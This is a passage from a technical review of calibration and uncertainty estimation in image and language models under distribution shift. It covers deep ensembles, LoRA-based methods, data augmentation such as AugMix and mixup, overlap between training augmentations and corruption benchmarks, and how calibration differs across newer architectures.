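Seligmann and colleagues also compared each method's CIFAR-10 predictions with those of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples described in the previous section. SWAG and dropout matched the samples more closely than the deep ensemble did. But closeness to the Bayesian posterior was a poor guide to accuracy at the highest corruption severity, where the ensemble was right 73% of the time, SWAG 70%, dropout 63% and the Monte Carlo samples themselves 59%.

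### Almost no gain for the language model

On comments and reviews, the ensemble's accuracy and calibration were almost the same as the ordinary network's. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members ended up with nearly the same solution because they all started from the same pretrained weights. If so, they would make mostly the same mistakes.

A shared starting point can't fully explain the failure, because the wildlife, satellite and cell networks also started from a common pretrained network, with only the last layer set at random, and their ensembles helped a great deal. Training length doesn't explain it either, since the wildlife networks received 97,000 updates and the comment networks 84,000. Perhaps the image networks had to change more, because they were pretrained on everyday photographs and then trained to classify cells or satellite images. Both text tasks used DistilBERT,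 so the failure could also be specific to that model.

Variational inference was the most accurate approach on text. It raised accuracy from 42% to 54% in the worst comment group and from 66% to 70% on reviews, but it more than doubled overconfidence on reviews. SWAG had the lowest calibration error in the worst comment group, 0.197 against 0.353 for the ordinary network, because it was less confident everywhere. Over all comments, its expected calibration error was higher than the ordinary network's, at 0.152 against 0.012.

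A worst-group accuracy below 50% in a two-class task suggests that the group consists mostly of comments with the rarer label. Even a well-calibrated classifier looks overconfident on a group selected that way.

### Ensembles that are worse calibrated than their members

Averaging lowers confidence whether or not the members are overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, concluded that ensembles have no inherent tendency to be well calibrated. For two classes, they defined a score that is zero for calibrated predictions, positive for overconfident ones and negative for underconfident ones. They proved that averaging always lowers it:

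score of ensemble = average score of members − 2 · variance of members' probabilities

In the three-to-two split above, the variance is 0.154, so the score falls by 0.31. If every member is calibrated, the ensemble is underconfident whenever two members differ. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) reached the same conclusion, in theory and in tests on CIFAR-100.

Rahaman and Thiery's own results on clean CIFAR-100 images show the effect:

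| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.78 |
| Single networks, temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.86 |
| Ensemble scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.77 |

The scaled networks had a mean confidence of about 71%, close to their accuracy. Averaging their predictions raised accuracy to 78% but lowered mean confidence to about 65%, leaving the ensemble underconfident by about 13 percentage points. Its predictions were still more informative than a single network's, with a lower NLL, and fitting one temperature after averaging corrected most of the calibration error.

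Real shifts, however, usually make single networks overconfident, so their confidence needs to be lower. Seligmann and colleagues found that the ordinary network was overconfident on all six tasks, and that averaging reduced this on all six, though only slightly on text. Rahaman and Thiery also found that overconfidence grew with an image's distance from the training set. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles were better calibrated than their members under real shifts, whether or not the members had been recalibrated.

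The formula still predicts when an ensemble will worsen calibration. In one of Rahaman and Thiery's tests, the networks had trained on blended pairs of images, which tends to make them underconfident. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, ECE was 6.6% for single networks and 15.1% for the ensemble. Fitting a temperature after averaging reduced the ensemble's ECE to 1.7%. The test used only one type of noise and 1,000 training images, but it shows that a shift doesn't always produce the overconfidence that ensembles correct.

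The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but adds that their advantage shrinks once the ensemble members are calibrated.

### Would one larger network do as well?

Seligmann and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks the size of one ensemble member, so their results don't show whether one larger network would perform better with the same resources as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues argued that a larger network can provide any benefit that comes from disagreement between members.

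One measure of a prediction's uncertainty is one minus the sum of its squared class probabilities. Under this measure, an ensemble's uncertainty is exactly the average uncertainty of its members plus their disagreement. For example, suppose three of five members give one of two classes a probability of 0.9 and the other two members give it 0.1. The ensemble's uncertainty is then 0.49, of which 0.18 is the members' average uncertainty and 0.31 is disagreement.

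Abe and colleagues tested whether ensembles have a special ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. If they did, their members should disagree more on shifted images than on familiar ones, even when the members' average uncertainty is the same. Across ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, disagreement was higher on shifted images overall, but almost identical on shifted and familiar images with the same average member uncertainty. The overall increase came from higher uncertainty in the individual members, which can be measured from a single network's output. In the same kind of test, exact Bayesian inference on a simpler model did produce extra disagreement on shifted data.

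An ensemble of four small networks and a single wider network had the same Brier score, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

Finally, they plotted results on shifted data against results on familiar data for more than 200 single networks and many ensembles. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks for accuracy, NLL and Brier score, so an ensemble was about as robust as one would expect from its performance on familiar data.

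The evidence is weaker for calibration. A single network's ECE on familiar data hardly predicted its ECE under shift, so Abe and colleagues had no trend to compare ensembles with and instead used a related measure based on squared gaps. They also acknowledge that ensembles reliably improve on a given network and that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always easy.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) proves a theorem that supports their view in a simple case, where a model's early layers stay random and its last layer has more than enough parameters to fit the data. Averaging infinitely many such models gives exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. Real networks also train their early layers, so the theorem doesn't establish whether the same is true of them.

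### Evidence from language models

Language models provide a counterexample when training data are scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. They fitted curves to estimate the lowest loss (average NLL of the next token) achievable with unlimited computing power. The estimated limit was 3.43 for a single model of increasing size and 3.34 for an ensemble of increasingly many 300-million-parameter models. An ensemble of three of these models beat the single model's estimated limit.

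Kim and colleagues suggest that each ensemble member learns only some of the useful features, and that different members learn different ones. They also trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's gain at an eighth of the size. They measured loss on similar text and accuracy on standard tests, but did not measure calibration under shift.

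When data are plentiful, a larger model usually still wins. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the avoidable part of a model's loss in two:

average member loss − E = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − E)

Here E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The first bracket is the loss that averaging removes, which depends on how much the members disagree. The second bracket contains the errors the members share, which no measure of disagreement can detect. If five networks all assign the true answer a probability of 10%, the first bracket is zero and the whole error is in the second.

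Across several families of public models, the part due to disagreement and the part due to shared errors both shrank as models grew, but the shared part shrank faster. In the fitted curves, a tenfold increase in model size reduces the disagreement part by about 24% to 37% and the shared part by about 42% to 53%. Disagreement should therefore capture a larger share of epistemic uncertainty in larger models. The size of that share is uncertain because E can only be estimated.

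At equal total size or equal training compute, most of the ensembles had a higher loss than a single larger model, though the gap generally narrowed with scale. On specialized text such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, disagreement was sometimes several times higher, and some ensembles beat the larger model. This is some evidence that ensembles help more on unfamiliar data, contrary to Abe and colleagues' finding for images, but these results again measure loss, not calibration.

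### Cheaper ensembles and fine-tuned models

Few users can pretrain several large models, so they look for ways to get an ensemble from one. BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, showed the danger: its members hardly disagreed on corrupted images. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement is lost when members share the first part of their training and then continue on the same data in different orders:

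share lost ≈ 0.857 · (b/T)^0.445

where b is the amount of shared training and T the total. Members that separate halfway lose about 63% of the disagreement between fully independent models. Those that separate for only the last tenth lose about 82%.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, uses even fewer resources. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. Pairs of LoRA models that separated after 62.5% of training disagreed a quarter to half as much as pairs that separated at the same point and then updated all their weights. The formula predicts that about 30% of the original disagreement remains when models separate at that point, so LoRA would leave roughly 8% to 15%. This is consistent with the failure of ensembles on Seligmann and colleagues' text tasks. Another group has reported diverse, well-calibrated LoRA ensembles in classification, but compared them with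 other models fine-tuned from the same starting point, not with independently pretrained ones.

Forcing ensemble members to differ did not reliably help. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded disagreement during training, the members disagreed more but each performed worse, which largely canceled the benefit. Seligmann and colleagues tested a variational method that pushes the members' weights apart. It was better calibrated than the deep ensemble on the poverty task, where the networks started from random weights. On wildlife photos, where they started from a pretrained network, it was no better than a single ordinary network.

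*ST-LoRA* (2026), a method for outlining crops in images, takes its ensemble members from a single LoRA training run. Training them on images altered in varied ways was critical for keeping calibration stable under shift.

Other methods keep one LoRA correction and make it random. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren et al., 2026) divides the correction into simple components and learns how often to switch each one off. It then averages the predictions from ten random selections of components. This resembles dropout with learned rates. All ten predictions share the same pretrained weights.

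Such methods lose calibration as questions become less familiar. *C-LoRA* (2025) adjusts the randomness to each question. For a seven-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on one set of science questions, it reports an ECE of 8.8% on similar questions from another set, 12.5% on chemistry and 18.2% on physics. Accuracy fell from 65% on the similar questions to 41% on chemistry and 31% on physics. These calibration errors were lower than those of the other methods tested, but an 18-point error at 31% accuracy is still large.

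*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compared fitting the uncertainty during fine-tuning with adding it afterwards by a Laplace approximation. The Laplace approximation had the lowest ECE on familiar questions and on slightly different ones. Under larger shifts, fitting during fine-tuning had the lowest ECE in three of four subjects (11.1% in computer science, 12.9% in health and 16.5% in law).

Fine-tuning ensemble members from different pretrained models is a more promising way to make them disagree. Roschewitz and colleagues got their best calibration from ensembles of fine-tuned image models, with three members drawn at random from a pool that included classifiers built on DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE. These four foundation models were pretrained differently, so the members did not all inherit the same weights. Building such an ensemble from public models requires only fine-tuning, but running it takes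 several times as much computation as running one model.

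## Data augmentation and its overlap with corruption benchmarks

Data augmentation changes only the training data, so unlike an ensemble, it adds no computation at prediction time. The network trains on altered copies of the examples, such as mirrored or cropped photographs, which usually keep their original labels. Researchers hope that a network that has learned to ignore many alterations will also ignore new ones.

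Augmentation has greatly improved results on corruption benchmarks, but part of the gain comes from training images that happen to resemble the test corruptions. That part doesn't carry over to unforeseen shifts.

### How AugMix works

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, proposed a method of the same name that alters each training image in three steps:

1. Make three copies of the image and put each through a chain of one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating it, sliding it sideways or reducing its number of color levels.
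2. Blend the three copies pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to one.
3. Blend the result with the original image, again using a random weight.

A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognizable. Short chains and blending give plenty of variety while keeping the object visible.

AugMix also changes the training objective. The network sees the original image and two AugMix versions of it, and gives three sets of probabilities, p₀, p₁ and p₂. The objective adds a penalty when these differ:

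loss = NLL(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

JS = ⅓ Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ M), with KL(p ‖ M) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / Mₖ)

M is the average of the three sets of probabilities, y is the correct label and λ sets the weight of the penalty. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero if the three predictions are identical. If there are two classes and the network gives the first one probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the divergence is about 0.06.

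Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues excluded noise, blur, and operations that change contrast, color, brightness or sharpness, to follow the benchmarks' rule against training on the test corruptions.

Most of the gain came from varying the augmentations. For one network, random chains of augmentations alone cut the error rate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 26.9% to 17.0%. Blending the chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency penalty lowered it to 11.2%.

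### Results on corrupted images

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues compared AugMix with several other kinds of augmentation. Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion:

x = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂, y = a·y₁ + (1 − a)·y₂

where a is a random number between 0 and 1. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels according to area. AutoAugment searches for the combination of operations that gives the best accuracy, in this case without the operations that overlap with the test.

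The team measured root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more than they do in ECE. These are averages over four networks on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Training | Error rate, clean | Error rate, corrupted | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted |
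|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4 | 29.0 | 5.7 | 23.0 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 | 4.2 | 19.6 |
| AutoAugment | 5.0 | 26.0 | 4.6 | 17.4 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 23.5 | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 |

AugMix's better calibration may come mostly from its better accuracy. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 16.5 points and calibration error fell by 14.5, roughly as expected if confidence had stayed the same. Mixup raised accuracy by only 5.5 points yet halved the calibration error, so it probably lowered confidence as well. On clean images, where there was little overconfidence to remove, mixup more than doubled the calibration error. *On Mixup Training* (2019) had earlier reported that mixup improves the calibration of single networks.

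Calibration can also improve with little change in accuracy. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) adds an objective that prepares the network for the worst data within a set distance of the training data. Adding this objective to NoisyMix, a method related to mixup, cut ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 20.76% to 7.77%, while accuracy changed by only 0.25 points.

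The usual score on ImageNet-C is a network's errors as a percentage of those made by AlexNet, an older network. AugMix lowered this score from 80.6 to 68.4 and the error rate on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. When Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues combined AugMix with an ensemble, calibration error stayed nearly flat as the corruptions grew more severe, even though the error rate rose.

### Training images that resemble the test

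Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training may not be enough to avoid overlap with the benchmark. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks with various simple augmentations and tested them on motion blur. None of the augmentations included blur, but the geometric ones helped a great deal and the color ones did not. Overlaying several shifted copies of an image, as AugMix does, looks much like motion blur.

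To measure such similarities, they described each alteration t by its average effect on a network's features:

f(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

Here h(x) is the last hidden layer of a network trained with only standard augmentation. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is then

distance = minₐ ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

where a runs over 100,000 random samples from the augmentation method and c over 100 samples of the corruption.

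The formula uses the closest sample because networks can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error rate on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy training images was almost zero. The distance between the averages grew steadily over the same range, so it predicted the error rate poorly.

They then trained a network on each of the 512 possible subsets of nine basic augmentation operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error rate was above 0.6, so networks generally made fewer errors on a corruption when their training augmentations were closer to it. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

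If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in the benchmark. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in feature space. They set the severities so that a network with standard augmentation made about as many errors as it did on ImageNet-C, and chose the selection method before looking at how other augmentations performed.

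| Training | Error rate, ImageNet-C | Error rate, new corruptions | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise, one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, to a square patch of each image. It kept one eighth of its gain on the new set, while AugMix kept about 60%. DeepAugment, which distorts an image's internal representation in another network, kept somewhat more than half of its gain when combined with AugMix.

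Five networks that were robust mainly for other reasons, such as more training data or a different architecture, showed no consistent drop on the new corruptions, so these corruptions were not simply harder.

However, the results depend on which corruptions are in the set. One of the ten, a kind of blue noise, is conceptually similar to impulse noise, although the distance measure placed it far away. Without that corruption and a checkerboard pattern, the error rate was 57.4% for standard training, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 54.3% for AugMix.

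Overlap is still easy to miss. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains partly on images with the fine detail removed and blocks any training step that would worsen calibration on the original images. The method cut ECE from 23.5% to 9.0% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. But its filter removes detail in the same way as JPEG compression, which is one of the 15 test corruptions. The filter splits each image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds their frequency components using the standard JPEG tables.

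### Does broad augmentation carry over?

Mintun and colleagues argue that augmentation can still help, because a method with many different operations is more likely to produce something close to a new corruption, and adding dissimilar operations usually does little harm. This would explain why AugMix kept more of its gain than Patch Gaussian.

They measured only error rates. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) measured calibration on the same new corruptions and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The paper's method, also called PixMix, blends training images with fractals and with patterns that strongly activate units in other networks. The table gives RMS calibration error in percent. AugMix was trained without its consistency penalty, which needs much more memory.

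| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.6 | 12.0 | 20.7 | 19.7 |
| Mixup | 5.8 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 44.6 |
| CutMix | 6.2 | 9.1 | 15.3 | 43.5 |
| AugMix | 4.5 | 9.2 | 15.0 | 13.2 |
| PixMix | 3.6 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 11.0 |

AugMix cut calibration error by 23% on ImageNet-C, 28% on the new corruptions and 33% on ImageNet-R. The gain was no smaller on the new corruptions, which supports the case for broad augmentation. However, calibration error there was still higher with AugMix than it was on ImageNet-C with standard training. Mixup and CutMix also reduced calibration error on both sets of corruptions but more than doubled it on ImageNet-R. PixMix had the lowest error on all three test sets, but the patterns it mixes into training images may resemble some of the new corruptions, which include overlaid waves, so its large gain there may partly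 reflect that overlap.

Natural shifts are a harder test. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. More accurate models usually do better on shifted data too, so the team measured how far each model exceeded the accuracy expected of it:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted from the original test set

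Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy predicted by a curve fitted to 78 standard models. For example, if standard models with 80% accuracy on the original test typically score 70% on the shifted one, a model that scores 80% on the original and 73% on the shifted test has an effective robustness of 3 points.

Across the non-standard models, effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. Results on the other natural shifts were similar. Training on much more varied data was the only approach that helped on several of them, and it did not always work.

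DeepAugment with AugMix was one exception, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over when the natural shift looks like the synthetic one. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs, so there is little reason to expect training on distorted images to help much there.

Taori and colleagues measured accuracy, which leaves calibration open. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report ECE on three natural shifts from the WILDS benchmark, with accuracy in brackets:

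| Training | Tissue slides | Wildlife photos | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.2% (87%) | 15.0% (78%) | 41.9% (52%) |
| Mixup | 2.6% (88%) | 3.5% (76%) | 25.2% (52%) |
| AugMix | 17.0% (71%) | 22.2% (49%) | 48.7% (27%) |

AugMix made calibration worse on all three, although in the same paper it halved ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The comparison may be unfair to AugMix. Its accuracy fell by about 28 points on wildlife photos, which suggests that the training setup didn't suit the method, whereas other teams found that it slightly improved accuracy on clean ImageNet images.

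Mixup, by contrast, greatly improved calibration on all three shifts with almost no loss of accuracy. But it did very badly on ImageNet-R, so a good result on one natural shift is weak evidence of how a method will do on another.

### When augmentation and ensembles clash

Ensembles and augmentation each tend to improve calibration under shift, so combining them seems natural. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, found that adding mixup to an ensemble made it more accurate but much worse calibrated on clean images. ECE for their deep ensembles of four networks was:

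| Training of the members | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| Mixup | 6.2% | 8.0% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Class-adjusted mixup | 1.9% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| AugMix | 0.6% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 6.7% |

The cause is underconfidence from both mixup and ensembling. Mixup trains a network on blended images with labels in matching proportions, such as 70% "ship" and 30% "truck". The network then gives correct answers on ordinary photographs with too little confidence. Averaging several such networks lowers confidence further wherever they disagree. Label smoothing, which also trains on softened labels, caused the same problem, especially when the smoothing was strong.

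The low confidence is useful on corrupted images because ordinary networks are overconfident there. The mixup ensembles were better calibrated than the standard ones on both corrupted datasets, so testing only on corrupted images would not have revealed the harm.

To fix this, Wen and colleagues apply mixup only to classes on which the model is overconfident. After each pass through the training data, they compare accuracy with mean confidence for each class on a validation set, and switch mixup off for any class whose accuracy is higher. In one run, mixup was active for cats and dogs more than 80% of the time, and for cars and ships less than 10%.

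For BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, the fix cut ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images from 6.4% to 1.2% and barely changed accuracy. It worked less well for deep ensembles, which were still worse calibrated on clean images than with standard training.

AugMix leaves labels unchanged, so Wen and colleagues expected no such clash. They were right about BatchEnsemble and about deep ensembles on CIFAR-10. But on clean CIFAR-100 images, AugMix raised the deep ensemble's ECE from 2.1% to 5.1%, so softened labels are probably not the only cause of the clash. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) reports better calibration on both familiar and shifted data when each ensemble member gets a different augmentation, with some unaltered images mixed in.

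### Corruptions in web-scale training data

Researchers can follow the rule against training on test corruptions only if they know what is in the training data. Many current image models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures collected from the web with little filtering. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and heavily compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. A model trained on that collection may do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included similar images.

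They built a replacement with six distortions meant to be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic: small pictures of similar color replace the tiles of the image.
- Glitch: horizontal bands and color channels shift sideways.
- Vertical lines: bent line segments replace the image.
- Geometric shapes: overlapping figures cover the image.
- Stickers: patches of other images cover parts of it.
- Luminance checkerboard: neighboring squares differ sharply in brightness.

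Each corruption has five intensities, and the task has only 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair. Models still performed much worse on it than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C.

A distorted image may be hard to classify because the distortion is unfamiliar or because it has removed the information needed to recognize the object. Li and colleagues checked this by training a large model on the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67% on stickers, so much of the necessary information was still in the images. The best models also matched or beat the best of 19 human participants overall, which suggests that their robustness doesn't come only from familiarity with common corruptions.

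The evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar is weaker. A standard measure of distance between image sets, computed from a network's features, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. But this measure compares whole collections, and Mintun and colleagues found that the nearest training examples matter more. LAION is so large that it could contain thousands of collages and glitched pictures without much effect on the distance.

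Li and colleagues did not measure calibration, so their LAION-C results do not show whether web-scale models stay calibrated on distortions they have rarely seen. Until someone measures this, a low ECE on ImageNet-C is weak evidence that such a model will stay calibrated under an unforeseen shift.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start by searching all the model's training data, including pretraining data and augmented images, for the closest matches to each test corruption. Outsiders can't do this when the training data are secret, so their best substitute is a corruption invented after the model was trained. This works only for a while, because published test images can end up in later web datasets.

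Researchers also need separate corruptions for development and for the final test. Mintun and colleagues point out that ImageNet-C has only 15 types of corruption, so it is easy to tune a method to them unintentionally. The four extra types supplied for development don't solve this, because they closely resemble the test types. Development and test corruptions should differ as much as possible, and researchers should report results for each corruption, since one or two can dominate an average.

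Calibration tests should include clean images and at least one natural shift. A method that lowers confidence everywhere will look good on any shift that causes overconfidence, as the mixup ensembles did, and its underconfidence will show only on clean images. The tests should also report accuracy and a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, alongside ECE, because a network can reduce its calibration error by making its predictions less informative.

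## Newer architectures and large-scale pretraining in image models

The choice of network may matter more than augmentation or ensembling. From 2017 to 2020, the evidence suggested that progress in network design was making calibration worse. Guo and colleagues had found that deeper and wider networks were more accurate but worse calibrated, and several later studies found the same. Image models also kept growing during this period.

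Newer image models mostly give reliable uncertainty estimates on everyday photographs, including corrupted ones. They can still be overconfident on medical and satellite images, and on kinds of familiar objects that were missing from their training data.

### A comparison of 180 models

Minderer and colleagues at Google measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Models in a family share a design and training method but differ in size. The researchers tested the classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on three shifted sets, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. They also used ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs chosen because a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

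Two of the newest model families, vision transformers (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, do not use convolution. A ViT divides an image into patches and learns which patches to combine information from. MLP-Mixer uses only fully connected layers. A third family, BiT, consists of conventional ResNets pretrained on large labeled image collections.

All three were accurate and well calibrated on ordinary photographs. Larger members of most families were slightly worse calibrated. In one pair of ViTs, the larger had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, against 19.4% and 1.0% for the smaller. Minderer and colleagues calculated the cost to a user who can send low-confidence images to a person for review. The larger ViT had a lower cost at every error cost and review rate they tried.

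Under corruption, ECE rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families, with or without temperature scaling. The effect of size also reversed, so that in most families the larger models were better calibrated on heavily corrupted images.

More pretraining data did not explain the differences. BiT models pretrained on three collections had these ECEs on ordinary photographs, after temperature scaling:

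| Network | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million images | 300 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.85% | 1.82% | 1.85% |
| ResNet-101, three times as wide | 2.72% | 3.11% | 2.36% |

Pretraining on the largest collection, which has about 230 times as many images as the smallest, made the networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on their calibration. Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture is probably a major cause of the differences between model families.

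That conclusion is not fully supported, because all their ViT and MLP-Mixer models also had large-scale pretraining. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained a ViT from random weights on ImageNet photographs sorted into 25 broad categories. Its ECE on familiar kinds of object was 8.4%, compared with 2.5% for a ResNet-50 also trained from random weights. The pretrained ViTs' good calibration therefore probably depends on their pretraining, even though extra pretraining data did little for BiT.

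### Does good calibration on clean images predict calibration under shift?

Minderer and colleagues found that the model families with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also had the best combination on the shifted datasets. Ovadia and colleagues had found in 2019 that better calibration on clean data often didn't mean better calibration on shifted data.

Both findings can be true because the two studies varied different things. Ovadia and colleagues compared methods on the same architecture. Temperature scaling, for example, can bring ECE on clean images close to zero without changing the features the network extracts from foggy images. In that case, a low ECE on clean images shows only that the temperature suits those images.

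Minderer and colleagues compared architectures, which differ in how much accuracy they lose when an image degrades. Accuracy limits overconfidence because mean confidence can't exceed 100%. A network that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10 percentage points on average, while one that is right half the time can be overconfident by up to 50. An architecture that keeps more of its accuracy in fog therefore can't become as overconfident as one that loses more.

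Clean ECE is a poor guide to calibration under shift when the candidate models barely differ on it. In the satellite study *Beyond Accuracy*, ECE on clean images averaged 3.4% for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 3.8% for general-purpose ones. Ranking the 16 encoders by clean ECE barely predicted their ECE ranking under medium cloud (rank correlation 0.07), and ranking them by clean accuracy worked somewhat better (0.27). ECE under medium cloud predicted ECE under the heaviest cloud much better (0.72), so anyone choosing an encoder would learn more from testing it under medium cloud than on clean images.

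Calibration rankings of architectures also change between tasks. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained 39,234 small convolutional designs on three datasets each and measured the calibration of the resulting 117,702 networks. A design's calibration on CIFAR-10 was a poor predictor of its calibration on CIFAR-100. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs in one part of the collection, the ranking on CIFAR-10 was negatively correlated with the ranking on a reduced version of ImageNet.

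### Models that start out underconfident

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found a different pattern in more recent models. They compared three older networks (a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, and BEiT and EVA are transformers pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images.

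On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for the ViT. The newer models were underconfident. As corruption increased, their accuracy and ECE both fell.

A falling ECE looks like robustness, but it can arise in a network whose confidence responds badly to shift. Suppose a network is right on 90% of ordinary images with a mean confidence of 80%, and its confidence falls half as fast as its accuracy when images degrade. Suppose also that recalibration on ordinary images adds 10 points to its confidence everywhere. The calibration errors below are the gaps between accuracy and confidence, in points:

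| Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error | Recalibrated confidence | Calibration error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 10 | 90% | 0 |
| 75% | 72.5% | 2.5 | 82.5% | 7.5 |
| 60% | 65% | 5 | 75% | 15 |
| 45% | 57.5% | 12.5 | 67.5% | 22.5 |

Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy throughout. Because the model starts out underconfident, its calibration error first shrinks, reaching zero at 70% accuracy, and then grows as the model becomes overconfident. Recalibration removes the initial underconfidence, so the model becomes overconfident as soon as accuracy starts to fall. In this example, the recalibrated model has the larger calibration error once accuracy drops below 80%.

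Hekler and colleagues saw the same reversal in real models. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photographs from 9.4% to 1.6%. It also improved calibration on ImageNetV2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. For EVA, it raised ECE by 1.8 points at corruption severity 4 and by 3.4 points at severity 5. Recalibrating such a model still makes sense for a user who expects mostly ordinary images, but one who expects severe shifts may do better without it.

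On ImageNetV2, a mild shift, the newer models' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older models' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. If the newer models began underconfident and the older ones overconfident, then confidence rose relative to accuracy by a similar amount in both groups, and they differed mainly in their starting points. Under harsher shifts, however, Hekler and colleagues report that the newer models moved less toward overconfidence. The newer models' ECE after recalibration also stayed below that of the older models, so some of their apparent robustness is real.

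Minderer and colleagues had already observed this effect in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only model family they studied that was trained with label smoothing. It was strongly underconfident on ordinary photographs, and its ECE improved under corruption. After temperature scaling, its ECE rose with corruption severity, as it did for every other family.

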